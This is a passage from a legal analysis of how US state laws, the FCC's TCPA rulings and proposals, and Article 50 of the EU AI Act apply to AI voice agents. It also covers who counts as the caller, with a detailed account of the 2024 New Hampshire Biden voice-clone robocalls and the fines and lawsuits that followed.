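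Pennsylvania also sets penalties per call. TCPAWorld's *Pennsylvania SB 992* (2026) puts the maximum at $1,000, or $3,000 if the person called is over 60. Wiley Connect puts the maximum under New York's companion law at $15,000 a day, which hardly depends on the number of calls.

### The FCC's proposal of 2024

In August 2024, the FCC proposed adding a national disclosure rule for telephone calls to its rules under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), but the rule is still a draft. The existing rules require callers who use an artificial or prerecorded voice to identify themselves at the start of the message, but not to mention the technology.

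The proposed duties would apply to an "AI-generated call", defined as an outbound call in which software produces the voice by computational means, such as machine learning or a large language model, to process natural language and communicate with the called party. The definition also includes texts produced in this way. It covers much more than AI voice agents. If a school secretary types a closure notice and a modern speech synthesiser reads it to 800 parents, those are probably AI-generated calls, even though the parents cannot converse with the machine. The calls would fall outside the definition if she recorded the notice in her own voice.

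The proposed disclosure would apply only to "outbound" calls, which excludes a customer's call to order a pizza. The FCC took this limit from the TCPA and said that it did not want to accidentally burden widely used customer service technology. But if the pizzeria's line is busy and the customer accepts an offer to be called back, the agent that returns the call is making an outbound call about the same pizza, and the disclosure would apply.

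Callers would have to disclose the use of AI when they ask for consent and again at the beginning of each call that uses an AI-generated voice. When asking for consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, they would have to explain clearly that these may include AI-generated calls. If the law requires written consent, as it does for telemarketing, the agreement would have to state that the person specifically authorises calls with AI-generated content.

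The FCC was unsure about the consent requirement. Banks and other large institutions already hold millions of consents that people gave before anyone mentioned AI, and the FCC asked whether those should remain valid, either indefinitely or for a limited time. It also asked whether people should be able to refuse AI-generated calls while still accepting ordinary recorded ones. That would give them more control, but someone who refused might be confused to receive a call from a synthetic voice that fell outside the definition. The FCC also asked whether a special tone or a visual sign could replace the spoken disclosure during the call. A tone would be shorter and could work in any language, but people would first have to learn what it meant.

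The FCC also asked whether some calls should need no extra disclosure. The case for an exemption is strongest for one-way messages such as the school's. Parents who hear a notice that doesn't respond to them are unlikely to think the secretary is on the line, and a sentence about AI would delay the information they need. Knowing which school is calling helps them more, and the existing rules already require the message to say so. The case for an exemption fails once the machine can reply, because people then start to mistake it for a person. A better rule might therefore depend on whether the person called can converse with the voice, rather than on how software produced the sound.

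The proposal would exempt people with speech or hearing disabilities. They could make calls in an artificial voice without prior consent and without the identification that the TCPA rules require, as long as the calls contained no advertising and, for calls to mobiles, the called party was not charged. The FCC thought there would be few such calls, mostly to friends and family who were expecting them, and asked whether scammers could abuse the exemption.

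The exemption is for calls "made by an individual" using technology designed to help people with such disabilities communicate by telephone. It would protect the man in the earlier example who types each sentence for a device to read aloud. His position is less certain if he has an ordinary commercial assistant make the whole call. An assistant designed for the general public might not qualify, even though he needs it more than most of its users do.

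The FCC had not turned the proposal into a final rule by May 2026, according to *US Voice AI Regulations 2026* (2026), a guide from the software company Softcery. The agency seems to have little interest in doing so, since it wrote in a March 2026 notice that it was not seeking comment on regulating the use of AI specifically.

The absence of a disclosure rule would matter more if the FCC relaxed its consent rules. In August 2026 the advocacy group Club for Growth asked the agency to allow political robocalls to mobiles without prior consent, including calls with AI-generated voices, according to *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026), which opposes the idea. If the FCC agreed, a campaign's AI agent could phone voters who had never consented, and no FCC rule would require it to disclose that its voice was artificial. In October an FCC spokesperson said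 the agency had no plans to issue an order on the petition (EconoTimes, *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*, 2026).

### Reaching a human, or somebody in the United States

People who call a company and reach an AI agent often want to speak to a person more than they want to be told that the agent is a machine. At present, the deployer usually decides whether they can reach a person.

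The most direct proposal is the Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025, a bipartisan Senate bill that would require call centres to tell consumers when they are communicating with AI and, on request, to transfer the call to a human in the United States. In Illinois, SB 2995 would have required businesses that use AI to communicate with consumers to offer a human during ordinary business hours, but it failed. A New York bill that included a general right to opt out of automated systems and work with a person also failed.

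The FCC's March 2026 notice, *Improving Customer Service and Protecting Consumers through Onshoring* (2026), is about foreign call centres, but it proposes a similar duty of disclosure. Telephone, cable and satellite television companies would have to tell customers at the beginning of a call if it is being handled abroad, and transfer them to a US call centre if they ask. Transferred customers should not wait longer than those who reached a US centre directly. The FCC also proposes to limit the share of calls that these companies handle abroad, and asks whether 30% would be appropriate. Unlike the 2024 proposal, these rules would apply to inbound calls, but they would not apply to the pizzeria because it isn't a communications company.

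AI is a minor subject of the notice. The FCC asks whether foreign callers who use artificial or prerecorded voices should have to disclose that the call comes from abroad and offer a transfer to a US call centre. It says any such requirement would apply equally to AI and older technology. It also asks commenters who suggest alternatives to explain how AI might be used in them.

A cable company could get around the proposal by closing its call centre in Manila and having an AI voice agent answer instead. With no foreign worker on the line, the customer would have no clear right to be transferred to a US representative. Even the agent's location is hard to determine, since the company, the model's servers and the telephony provider may all be in different places. A limit on foreign staff may therefore encourage companies to replace them with software, although the stated aim is to bring the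 jobs home. The Senate bill handles this better because it would let a customer who is talking to AI ask for a human.

### Whether federal action could override the state duties

Since December 2025, the Trump administration has tried to restrict state AI laws. An executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a statement that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel state law. Colorado replaced its act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it.

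The argument that a law conflicts with the FTC Act looks particularly weak when the law requires a company to disclose that the speaker is a machine. The FTC Act often requires the same disclosure, so a company can obey both laws with the same sentence.

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place state rules for deployers and users, along with laws that apply to business generally. The duties in Maine and Utah fall on businesses that use AI to deal with customers, so they should survive. However, courts could read "developer" broadly enough to include a business that builds its own agent on somebody else's model. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, has called for a version that would also preserve any state law more protective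 than the federal one.

Companies object to the state laws mainly because there are so many of them. At the panel Keith reported on, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, said that inconsistent requirements are especially expensive for small businesses. This objection is serious for audits or age checks but weaker for telephone agents, because an honest announcement at the start of every call, with a reminder later, would satisfy most of the duties described here. The exception is California's natural-voice requirement, which a nationwide deployer could not meet this way.

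### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with AI. The information must be clear and must be given no later than the first interaction. The duty applies regardless of who placed the call, whether anything is for sale or whether the person is a consumer.

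No disclosure is necessary if the use of AI is obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances. This exception probably covers a flat synthetic voice that introduces itself as the automated ordering line, but not a voice that hesitates and says "uh". The exception could grow without any change in its wording. If most pizzerias use agents in a few years, a reasonably well-informed customer will expect one, and a provider could argue that even a very natural voice no longer needs an announcement. The better reply is that people who expect machines still can't tell which calls come from them, so the use of AI on a particular call is not obvious.

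The duty also falls on a different company, the provider, which is roughly whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. In the order call, the provider is normally the platform, and the pizzeria is only a deployer. Placing the duty on the platform helps because one platform can build the announcement into thousands of businesses' agents, but the pizzeria usually writes its agent's instructions and may be able to delete the opening line. A pizzeria that builds its own agent on a model such as GPT-Live may itself be the provider.

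The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. In its proposal for the 2026 amendments, the European Commission offered some providers more time to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but it did not propose delaying this one. The maximum fine for a breach is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

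### Three calls under three laws

The laws of Maine, Utah and the EU treat the booking, sales and order calls differently. In the table, the agent sounds natural and has not yet said that it is a machine.

| | Maine | Utah | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking call | Probably no duty, because the restaurant's employee is not a consumer | No duty on the diner, who is not the seller | Disclosure by the first interaction, unless AI use is obvious |
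| Sales call | Clear disclosure, with no fixed moment | Disclosure if the customer asks, or at the start if the rule for regulated occupations applies | Disclosure by the first interaction, unless AI use is obvious |
| Order call | Clear disclosure, with no fixed moment | Disclosure if the customer asks | Disclosure by the first interaction, unless AI use is obvious |

A customer in Utah who phones in an order to a pizzeria and never asks whether the agent is a machine can pay and hang up without finding out. In Maine, the pizzeria has to tell a customer who could reasonably take the agent for a person. In the EU, it would also have to tell the customer early enough for them to choose how to conduct the conversation, perhaps by repeating the address.

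Neither American law in the table protects an employee who answers a booking call from a machine, even though such calls started the public argument about machines that sound human. Both states wrote their rules for customers who deal with a business, but here the machine is calling the business. These two laws do not entitle the employee to an answer even if she asks outright whether the caller is a machine. The FCC's proposal might have helped, since a booking is an outbound call, but its disclosure is meant for consumers and it is unclear whether it would cover calls to a restaurant's landline. When Google's agent announces itself to a restaurant in Portland or Salt Lake City, it is following Google's own policy, which the company could change.

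## What counts as an artificial voice under US robocall law

The insurer in the sales call needs consent under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) if its agent speaks in an "artificial or prerecorded voice". Otherwise, the insurer can use the agent much like a human salesperson, who may call strangers whose numbers are not on the National Do Not Call Registry.

The phrase "artificial or prerecorded voice" appears in two clauses of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The mobile clause makes it unlawful "to make any call" to a mobile number "using any automatic telephone dialing system or an artificial or prerecorded voice". The home clause forbids anyone to "initiate" a call to a home telephone line in which such a voice is used "to deliver a message". Both make exceptions for consent and emergencies. The plaintiff in the Ninth Circuit case *Howard v. Republican National Committee*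 (2026) sued under both clauses. The Act does not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice".

### The FCC's ruling of February 2024

On 8 February 2024, weeks after calls using a cloned voice of President Biden reached voters in New Hampshire, the FCC issued a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of how it reads an existing law. It held that the restrictions in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act "encompass current AI technologies that generate human voices", so callers who use such voices need consent.

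The FCC gives its main reason in half a sentence, saying that AI voices are artificial "because a person is not speaking them". A footnote cites *Trim v Reward Zone USA LLC*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that described artificial voices as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". The decision is weaker support than it seems, because *Trim* was about silent text messages and the court did not need to decide anything about AI speech.

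The FCC also relied on its earlier decision about soundboards. A soundboard operator listens to the called party and replies by clicking on recorded clips, so a person directs the conversation but the called party hears only recordings. Two companies, NorthStar Alarm and Yodel Technologies, asked the FCC to rule that the Act does not restrict such calls. According to the National Law Review, Yodel argued that a person chose each clip in real time and that the FCC's 1992 rules were meant only for entirely prerecorded messages. An FCC bureau rejected both petitions in December 2020, reasoning that the caller still uses a prerecorded voice even if a person picks the clips. Mintz's *TCPA Regulatory Update* (2021) points out that the bureau discussed only calls to homes, although the mobile clause contains the same words.

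In 2024 the FCC applied this reasoning to AI. Soundboard calls needed consent even though they were conversations controlled by a person, which is a good answer to the argument that an AI agent is different because it can hold a conversation. The FCC added that the Act has no exception for technology claimed to be the equivalent of a live agent. But soundboard clips were recorded in advance, so the earlier decision does not show that speech generated during a call is "prerecorded". Whether the Act covers that speech therefore depends on whether the voice is "artificial".

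The title of the FCC's press release, "FCC Makes AI-Generated Voices in Robocalls Illegal", overstated the ruling. The reminder call is a robocall under the ruling's own definition, but it remains lawful if the patient has agreed to such calls. Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the agency, said more carefully in an accompanying statement that the calls are illegal "unless callers have obtained prior express consent". "Makes" is also wrong, because the agency was interpreting a 1991 law and could not create a new offence in such a ruling. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) corrected media reports of a ban and noted that the ruling doesn't require consent for using AI to write text.

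### Why the Act covers a conversational agent

The argument can be made without the FCC. For a sales call to a mobile, it goes like this:

1. The caller makes a call to a mobile number.
2. The customer hears a voice.
3. The voice is artificial.
4. The caller makes the call using that voice.
5. The customer has not consented, and there is no emergency.
6. The call is therefore unlawful.

The parties are unlikely to dispute that there was a call, although it can be hard to say which company made it. They could dispute whether the customer heard a "voice", because the court in *Trim* relied on a dictionary that defines a voice as a sound from the human larynx. Taken literally, that definition would exclude every speech synthesiser and leave "artificial voice" with nothing to describe. The sensible reading is therefore that an artificial voice imitates a natural one, as an artificial leg imitates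 a natural leg.

An artificial voice must be audible, so written conversations don't count. Troutman Pepper's *Federal Court Finds Text Messages From a Chatbot Do Not Constitute a* (2022) describes a case in which the plaintiff argued that a chatbot's texts gave the impression of an interactive human "voice". The court dismissed the claim, though it did not find the argument frivolous. An insurer could therefore have a language model text the same sales pitch it would give in a call without using an artificial voice, although other parts of the Act might still apply.

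The argument depends mostly on the premise that the voice is artificial. The FCC's reason for accepting that premise is that software produces the sound and nobody is speaking. TCPAWorld's *AI CALLS AFTER MCLAUGHLIN*, a post on a blog for companies that defend these suits, gives a worse reason, which is that the premise is almost impossible to deny because the technology is "literally named 'Artificial Intelligence'". The Act restricts artificial voices, whether or not any intelligence is involved, so it would cover a recorded announcement from a 1980s speech synthesiser but not a human reading out a language model's words.

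The last requirement is that the caller make the call "using" the voice. An ordinary agent meets it because its voice is the first thing the customer hears after picking up. The requirement matters more when a human starts the conversation, as *Howard* shows.

### Objections to this reading

The Act requires consent for calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded" voice, so an artificial voice needs consent even if it is not prerecorded. A company could object that its agent's voice is not prerecorded because the agent composes each reply during the call. TCPAWorld calls this plausible, and it is probably right for most of what an agent says, though not for an opening line that the deployer stores as an audio clip. To avoid the consent requirement, however, the company would also have to argue that "artificial" means no more than "prerecorded", which would make one of the two words redundant.

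It could also argue that Congress in 1991 was thinking of machines that played a message and could not listen. Much of the annoyance came from being unable to ask a question or say no, and a good AI agent allows both. This has some force as an argument about whether such calls are bad. The FCC conceded that AI-generated calls may not annoy everyone, and replied that people who like them can consent.

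The argument is weaker as a reading of the statute's words. Artificial voices were already familiar in 1991, since Stephen Hawking had been speaking through a synthesiser since the mid-1980s. Congress could have restricted only recordings or only machines that cannot reply, but it did neither. It also stated in its formal findings that people consider automated or prerecorded calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". An agent that answers questions politely can still interrupt someone's dinner, and one company can run thousands of such agents at once.

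The third objection relies on the phrase "to deliver a message". The company might say that a message is fixed and goes one way, whereas an agent has a conversation. But the phrase appears only in the home clause, so the objection does not apply to claims under the mobile clause. Many mobiles also count as home telephones. In *Howard*, neither side disputed that the plaintiff's mobile was also his residential line. A plaintiff with such a phone can avoid the objection by relying on the mobile clause.

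On calls to a home landline, the phrase "deliver a message" matters but excludes very little. "Your appointment is tomorrow at nine" is a message, even if the patient can answer it. NorthStar argued that a soundboard does not deliver a message because the operator plays many short clips rather than one continuous recording, but the FCC bureau was not persuaded. The strongest case for exclusion would be an opinion poll in which the agent only asks questions. But FCC rules require the agent to identify the caller at the start, so an agent that follows them delivers at least one message before its first question.

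### What *McLaughlin* did to the ruling

The FCC's reading used to be very hard for a defendant to challenge. The federal Hobbs Act lets companies contest certain agency orders in an appeals court soon after the agency issues them, and some courts treated orders that survived this period as binding in later lawsuits. The Supreme Court ended that practice on 20 June 2025 in a case about faxed advertisements. It held 6–3 that district courts must interpret the statute themselves while giving "appropriate respect" to the agency's view, according to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that companies that pass up the early challenge should not get another chance when they are sued, as Telecompetitor's *Supreme Court Weakens Influence of FCC on Lower Courts* reports.

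The 2024 ruling is still the FCC's official position. But if a customer sues the insurer over the sales call, the insurer can now ask the judge to decide that the FCC misread the Act. A judge in another state may decide differently, so an insurer that calls people nationwide would have to plan for the stricter decision.

How much weight courts give the ruling will depend on its reasoning, which is brief. No one who commented on the FCC's inquiry opposed its conclusion, so the agency never had to answer the objections above in detail. Still, its basic point, that a voice is artificial when no person is speaking, is a good reading of the text, and a judge could reach it independently. The ruling is most vulnerable where the FCC's examples go further than that reasoning supports, as they do in some of the hard cases below.

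*McLaughlin* can also hurt callers. If the FCC announced that conversational agents are not artificial voices, a company that relied on the announcement could still lose in court.

### What the text-message cases show about method

Courts have used their new freedom mostly in disputes about text messages. Those rulings show how judges now interpret a law that predates the technology in dispute, but they don't settle any question about AI voices.

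The most important case is *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, which the Seventh Circuit decided on 14 July 2026. The plaintiffs had received marketing texts for home sleep tests, even after they replied "STOP" and put their numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. They sued under a provision for people who receive more than one unlawful "telephone call" within a year. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Are Not “Calls”* (2026), the three judges unanimously held that a text is not a telephone call. Dictionaries from 1991 defined a telephone call as communication by sound, and the first text message was not sent until 1992. The judges accepted that an old term can sometimes include new technology but refused to extend this one to texts, and they did not defer to the FCC.

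A district court in Florida had reasoned the same way in March, according to *ANOTHER ONE* (2026), a post on TCPAWorld, the blog of the law firm that won the case. The Ninth Circuit disagrees about texts, at least under the clauses that restrict artificial voices. In *Howard* it held that a "call" is any attempt to communicate by telephone, including by text, and said it would reach this result without deferring to the FCC.

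WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) warns that other courts could apply the reasoning in *Steidinger* to other parts of the Act. That reasoning is unlikely to help a company with a voice agent much, because the agent communicates by voice over a telephone and so fits the narrow 1991 meaning of "telephone call" that defeated the text-message plaintiffs. According to Burr & Forman's *Seventh Circuit Holds Text Messages Do Not Support TCPA Claim*, the court also noted that Congress had worried about telemarketers tying up lines that people need in an emergency, and that texts don't do this. An agent's call occupies the line just as a recorded message does.

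A judge who reads each word of the Act as people understood it in 1991 will not extend it to a new practice merely because that practice is as irritating as the practices it already covers. Plaintiffs therefore have more reason to worry about this method when they rely on the Act's general purpose.

### When a human begins the call

In *Howard*, the Republican National Committee texted a video of Ivanka Trump to an Arizona man in October 2020. The video downloaded automatically but played only if he tapped it. He sued because he had never agreed to receive an artificial or prerecorded voice.

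He lost by two votes to one. The majority agreed that the text was a call and that the video contained a voice. But it held that to "make" or "initiate" a call means to begin it, so the Act restricts only the use of an artificial or prerecorded voice to begin a call. Here the call began in silence, and the voice came later, if the recipient chose to hear it. The majority thought the opposite reading would lead to absurd results, such as a company's employee breaking the law by phoning a customer and then putting the customer on hold with music that had vocals.

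Judge Johnnie Rawlinson, dissenting, accused the majority of adding words to the statute, which bans calls made "using" such a voice and does not require the voice to come first. EPIC's *Divided Ninth Circuit Panel Invents “Choose to Listen” Exemption* (2026) takes the same side, as EPIC had in a brief to the court.

The decision changes nothing for most AI voice agents, because an agent that speaks when the customer answers has begun the call with an artificial voice. The same is probably true if the agent reaches voicemail and composes a message, since the majority treated a fully prerecorded voicemail as a violation and distinguished it from a live speaker's message.

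The decision matters much more for a call that a human starts and an AI agent continues. The majority gave the example of a live caller who asks whether the recipient is willing to complete an automated survey, and said the Act does not cover such a call. An insurer could do the same with a human greeter. If the greeting and question take fifteen seconds, one greeter could in principle start 240 conversations an hour and leave the selling to AI agents. California's section 2874 has long required something similar as a safeguard for calls that play recordings, but callers elsewhere could use a human greeter to avoid the federal consent rule.

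The law is less clear if the greeter switches to the agent without asking. The call still began with a live voice, which is what matters under the majority's reading of "make". But the majority also relied on the recipient's choice, and a customer who suddenly hears a machine has not chosen to. JD Supra's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call Does Not* describes a similar decision from October 2025. The court held that making a call means dialling, placing or initiating it, so a recording that played later in a live operator's call did not count. *Howard* binds federal courts in nine western states, but other appeals courts may prefer the dissent.

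### No ruling yet on a conversational agent

No court appears to have decided whether an AI agent that converses with the called party uses an artificial voice. At least two recent lawsuits could raise the question. In July 2026, a plaintiff in Texas accused a mass tort law firm and its affiliates of soliciting clients with AI-generated calls, according to Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls*. *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports a Massachusetts man's claim that a car dealer kept phoning to ask whether he would sell his car. But Kalmowitz describes these calls as both AI and prerecorded. If they were recordings, the court could rule for the plaintiff without considering what "artificial" means.

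People who want more freedom to use AI voices also seem to assume that the Act restricts their use. According to The Dispute Index's *Political AI robocalls without consent* (2026), the Club for Growth's petition for a waiver for political calls proposes call limits and opt-outs in place of consent, and was still pending on 20 October 2026. The group would not need a waiver for AI voices if it were confident that the Act did not count them as artificial.

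Plaintiffs may find it harder to prove what kind of voice they heard than to define an artificial one. In an earlier case, *Blair v. Assurance IQ*, the plaintiff could only describe what he had heard. Manatt's *Timing, Content and ‘Unnatural’ Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive* explains that the court let his claim proceed because, among other details, the speaker's tone, cadence and timing had sounded unnatural. A modern agent gives fewer such clues, and a long pause before it answers could also be caused by a bad line. Plaintiffs will need other evidence, such as the caller's marketing. *DENIED!* (Iryna, 2026) describes a 2026 case in which the complaint cited the defendant's own website, which promoted automatic "voicemail drops", and the court refused to dismiss the claim.

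An agent that identifies itself as AI gives a plaintiff strong evidence that the voice was artificial, which the plaintiff would otherwise have to prove by other means. Disclosure adds no legal risk for a company that has proper consent, but a company without consent has a legal reason to hide its use of AI, in addition to the sales it would lose by disclosing it. This is another argument for making disclosure compulsory.

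### Testing the definition

According to a commentary on JD Supra, the test under the FCC's ruling is whether a real person is speaking in real time. This test is workable and makes most of the cases below easier to decide.

If a call centre worker in Manila talks to a customer in Ohio through software that changes the worker's accent, the voice is probably not artificial, because the worker chooses and speaks the words. The contrary argument is that the software may rebuild the speech completely, so that no person made the sound the customer hears. But mobile networks also compress speech and reconstruct it at the other end, so if reconstruction were enough, almost every mobile call would use an artificial voice.

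The same kind of software could make a fraudster sound like the customer's grandson. The FCC named voice cloning as its leading example of an artificial voice on the grounds that no person is speaking, but that reason does not apply when the fraudster speaks live through the clone. A court that applied the Act to the fraudster because the FCC had named voice cloning would struggle to explain why the worker in Manila is different. If the court followed the FCC's reason instead, the Act would cover neither of them. That result is more consistent and gives up little protection, because fraud laws apply to the fraudster whatever voice he uses.

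**A person who types and lets a device speak.** The Act's wording seems to cover calls to mobiles by the man who cannot speak and types each sentence for a device to say. He chooses every word and is, for the listener's purposes, the person on the line, but a synthesiser makes the sound. Reading "artificial voice" as "a voice whose words no person chose" would exclude his calls, but nothing in the text supports that reading, and it would also have meant that soundboard operators' calls did not use an "artificial" voice. The FCC's 2024 proposal to exempt callers who type their words suggests that the agency also thinks the Act now applies to them. An exemption is the right solution. Until there is one, the man depends on the consent of the people he calls and on their not wanting to sue him.

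**A human who reads an AI script.** An insurer's salesperson reads aloud replies that a language model generates during the call in response to what the customer says. Because the voice is natural, the artificial-voice rule doesn't require the customer's consent, even if the salesperson never changes a word. The customer hears the same pitch that an AI voice agent would give, including any false claims the model makes. But the calls cost more, because each salesperson can hold only one conversation at a time, and this limits how many people the insurer can bother. That limit seems a better defence of the distinction between natural and artificial voices than the idea that the customer is really dealing with a human.

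The Act does not cover the pizzeria's agent as long as it only answers calls. If the agent takes an order and then phones the delivery driver's mobile to pass on the address, it is making a new call in an artificial voice, and the pizzeria needs the driver's consent.

The called party may have an agent too. If the insurer's agent phones a woman's mobile and her own assistant answers and screens the call, no human has to listen to it. Her assistant has not made a call, but the insurer has still made one with an artificial voice, and neither clause contains an exception for calls that no human hears.

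## Who is the caller when software dials

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) puts the duty to obtain consent on whoever "makes" a call to a mobile or "initiates" one to a home telephone, but it defines neither verb. The caller is obvious when one person dials another, but an insurer's AI sales call involves the insurer, the platform and the originating provider. A call placed by a consumer assistant also involves the user, who gave the instruction but may not know whom the assistant phoned. Liability runs from $500 to $1,500 a call, so each party has a reason to argue that another was the caller.

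### The FCC's test

In a 2013 ruling, the FCC said that a company initiates a call when it "takes the steps necessary to physically place a telephone call". A company that merely has "some role, however minor" in the events leading to the call generally does not. In 2015 the FCC added that someone else can be "so involved" in placing a particular call that the law treats them as having initiated it. This depends on all the circumstances, including whether a platform knowingly let its customers use it for unlawful purposes or wilfully helped them falsify their numbers.

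The word "physically" does little to identify the caller. The insurer's employee clicks "start campaign", the platform's server sends a request and the provider's equipment rings the telephone, so any of the three could be said to have physically placed the call. In practice, the FCC looked mainly at who made the decisions, as its treatment of three apps in the 2015 ruling shows.

YouMail sent automatic text replies to people who had left its users a voicemail. The FCC held that YouMail was not the caller because the user decided whether to send replies, who received them and most of their content. By one account, Glide, a video messaging app, texted an advertisement for itself to everyone in a user's address book unless the user opted out. The FCC held that Glide was the caller if it worked that way. TextMe also wrote its own advertisement, but the user had to tap "invite your friends",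 select some or all of them and press another button to send. The FCC was uneasy about TextMe's control of the wording, but decided that the user was the caller because the user in effect programmed the dialler by making these choices.

The TextMe decision matters most for AI voice agents, because nobody chooses an agent's exact words in advance. If writing the message made a company the caller, the platform or the company supplying the language model would be the caller in almost every case. The FCC gave more weight to who chose the recipients and triggered the messages than to who wrote them.

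A business can also be liable for a call that somebody else made. Under the FCC's 2013 ruling, a seller may be liable for calls by a telemarketer that acts as its agent, that it allows to look like its agent, or whose calls it later approves. An insurer, for example, can't escape liability just by hiring another company to do the calling. This liability normally passes from the hired company up to its client, so it is of little use in suing a platform over what its customer did. The law of agency applies to people and companies, so an AI voice agent is not an agent in this sense but equipment that one of them uses.

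Since *McLaughlin*, courts no longer have to follow the FCC's interpretations, and the law firm Troutman (2025) expects defendants to contest the agency's reading of "make" and "initiate". A judge who doesn't find the "so involved" part of the test in the statute could drop it, which would help platforms. A judge could also decide that a company whose servers dial 10,000 numbers has plainly made 10,000 calls, no matter who uploaded the list.

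### The New Hampshire calls

The best-documented dispute about who was responsible for AI-voiced calls concerns a recording, not a conversational agent. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters heard a clone of President Biden's voice discouraging them from voting in the state's presidential primary. Several people and companies helped make those calls, and the law treated each of them differently.

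The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reconstructs the weekend from emails and interviews. On Friday 19 January, the political consultant Steve Kramer asked Voice Broadcasting, a recorded-message company, for a Sunday night robocall to perhaps 25,000 numbers. At 8:57 the next morning, he emailed a script to an acquaintance, a New Orleans magician, who used ElevenLabs software to make two versions in Biden's voice and returned them by 10:13. Kramer's father paid the magician $150.

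The message used Biden's favourite word, "malarkey", and told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", although they could vote in both that election and the primary. Kramer wanted the calls to show a New Hampshire number because people are more likely to answer a local one. He picked the mobile number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party. He found it in the filings of a group asking voters to write in Biden's name. He sent Voice Broadcasting the number, the recording, a list of likely Democratic voters and a starting time of 6:15 p.m.

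Voice Broadcasting suggested adding a sentence on how to avoid future calls, and Kramer agreed. The new sentence told people to call Sullivan. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m., using the equipment of an affiliate, Life Corporation. Life passed thousands of them to Lingo Telecom, the originating provider. Lingo signed the calls under STIR/SHAKEN, the system telephone companies use to vouch cryptographically for a caller's number. Lingo gave them the highest rating without verifying that its customer had any connection to Sullivan's number.

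Sullivan was out at dinner when strangers started calling back, and she spent the time until the primary trying to correct the message. On Monday Kramer texted the magician a news story about the calls, wrote "shhhhhhh", and told him that nobody could trace them because the number was false. Investigators traced the calls through Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting to Kramer. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

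### The fine, the settlement and the acquittal

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids anyone to "cause" the display of a misleading number with intent to defraud or do harm. The FCC's rule adds that a person may cause this directly or indirectly, so Kramer was liable even though he had not dialled any numbers. The agency verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious.

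The FCC proposed fining Lingo $2 million. Under the FCC's *Order* (2024) of 21 August, Lingo settled for $1 million and a compliance plan that included stricter checks on its customers. Because the FCC pursued Lingo for vouching for a number it had not checked, the agency did not have to show that Lingo was the caller.

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer under its election laws, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 felony charges of voter suppression and 11 lesser charges of impersonating a candidate, as Ramer (2025) reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. Kramer admitted organising the calls and testified that he wanted to warn the country about AI. His lawyers argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it, and that he had not impersonated a candidate because the message never gave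 Biden's name and Biden was not on the ballot. Neither argument concerned who made the calls. Kramer told the Associated Press that he would not pay the FCC's fine.

### The voters' lawsuit

In March 2024 the League of Women Voters, its New Hampshire branch and three voters sued Kramer, Voice Broadcasting, Life and Lingo, but not the magician or ElevenLabs. Their claims were under the TCPA, the federal Voting Rights Act and two state laws on political calls. Kramer never appeared, but Voice Broadcasting and Life asked the court to dismiss the claims against them.

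On 26 March 2025, Judge Steven McAuliffe refused the companies' request (U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire, *Order*, 2025). The companies had argued that they did not initiate the calls and that political calls to landlines need no consent. McAuliffe did not decide whether these calls qualified for the political exemption, because even exempt calls must offer a working way to opt out, and telling people to ring Kathy Sullivan did not meet that requirement.

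The judge assumed without deciding that neither company had initiated the calls. They could still be liable, depending on what they knew and how deeply they were involved. The best evidence against them was the opt-out sentence, which Voice Broadcasting could hardly have suggested adding without some idea of what the rest of the message said. In the companies' favor, Kramer had told a radio interviewer that the company he used to send the calls did not know about the scheme. The judge did not weigh that statement against the opt-out sentence, because at this stage he had to take the voters' allegations as true.

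One step in his reasoning is hard to follow. Under the 2015 test, a company that is involved enough in a call counts as having initiated it, so it makes little sense to assume that a company did not initiate a call and then ask whether it was involved enough. He probably meant to assume only that the companies had not physically placed the calls. Even that assumption is generous to Voice Broadcasting, which the FCC had described as having "initiated 9,581 calls".

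The order also drew on earlier cases against companies that place or carry calls for others. A Wisconsin court had written that a provider of automatic dialling "cannot blithely sit back and blame his customers". A Florida court had let a claim proceed against the telephone company Smartbiz, which had allegedly received about 250 notices of fraudulent calls and kept connecting them. A telephone company that only carries calls faces much less legal risk, at least until someone tells it that the calls are illegal.

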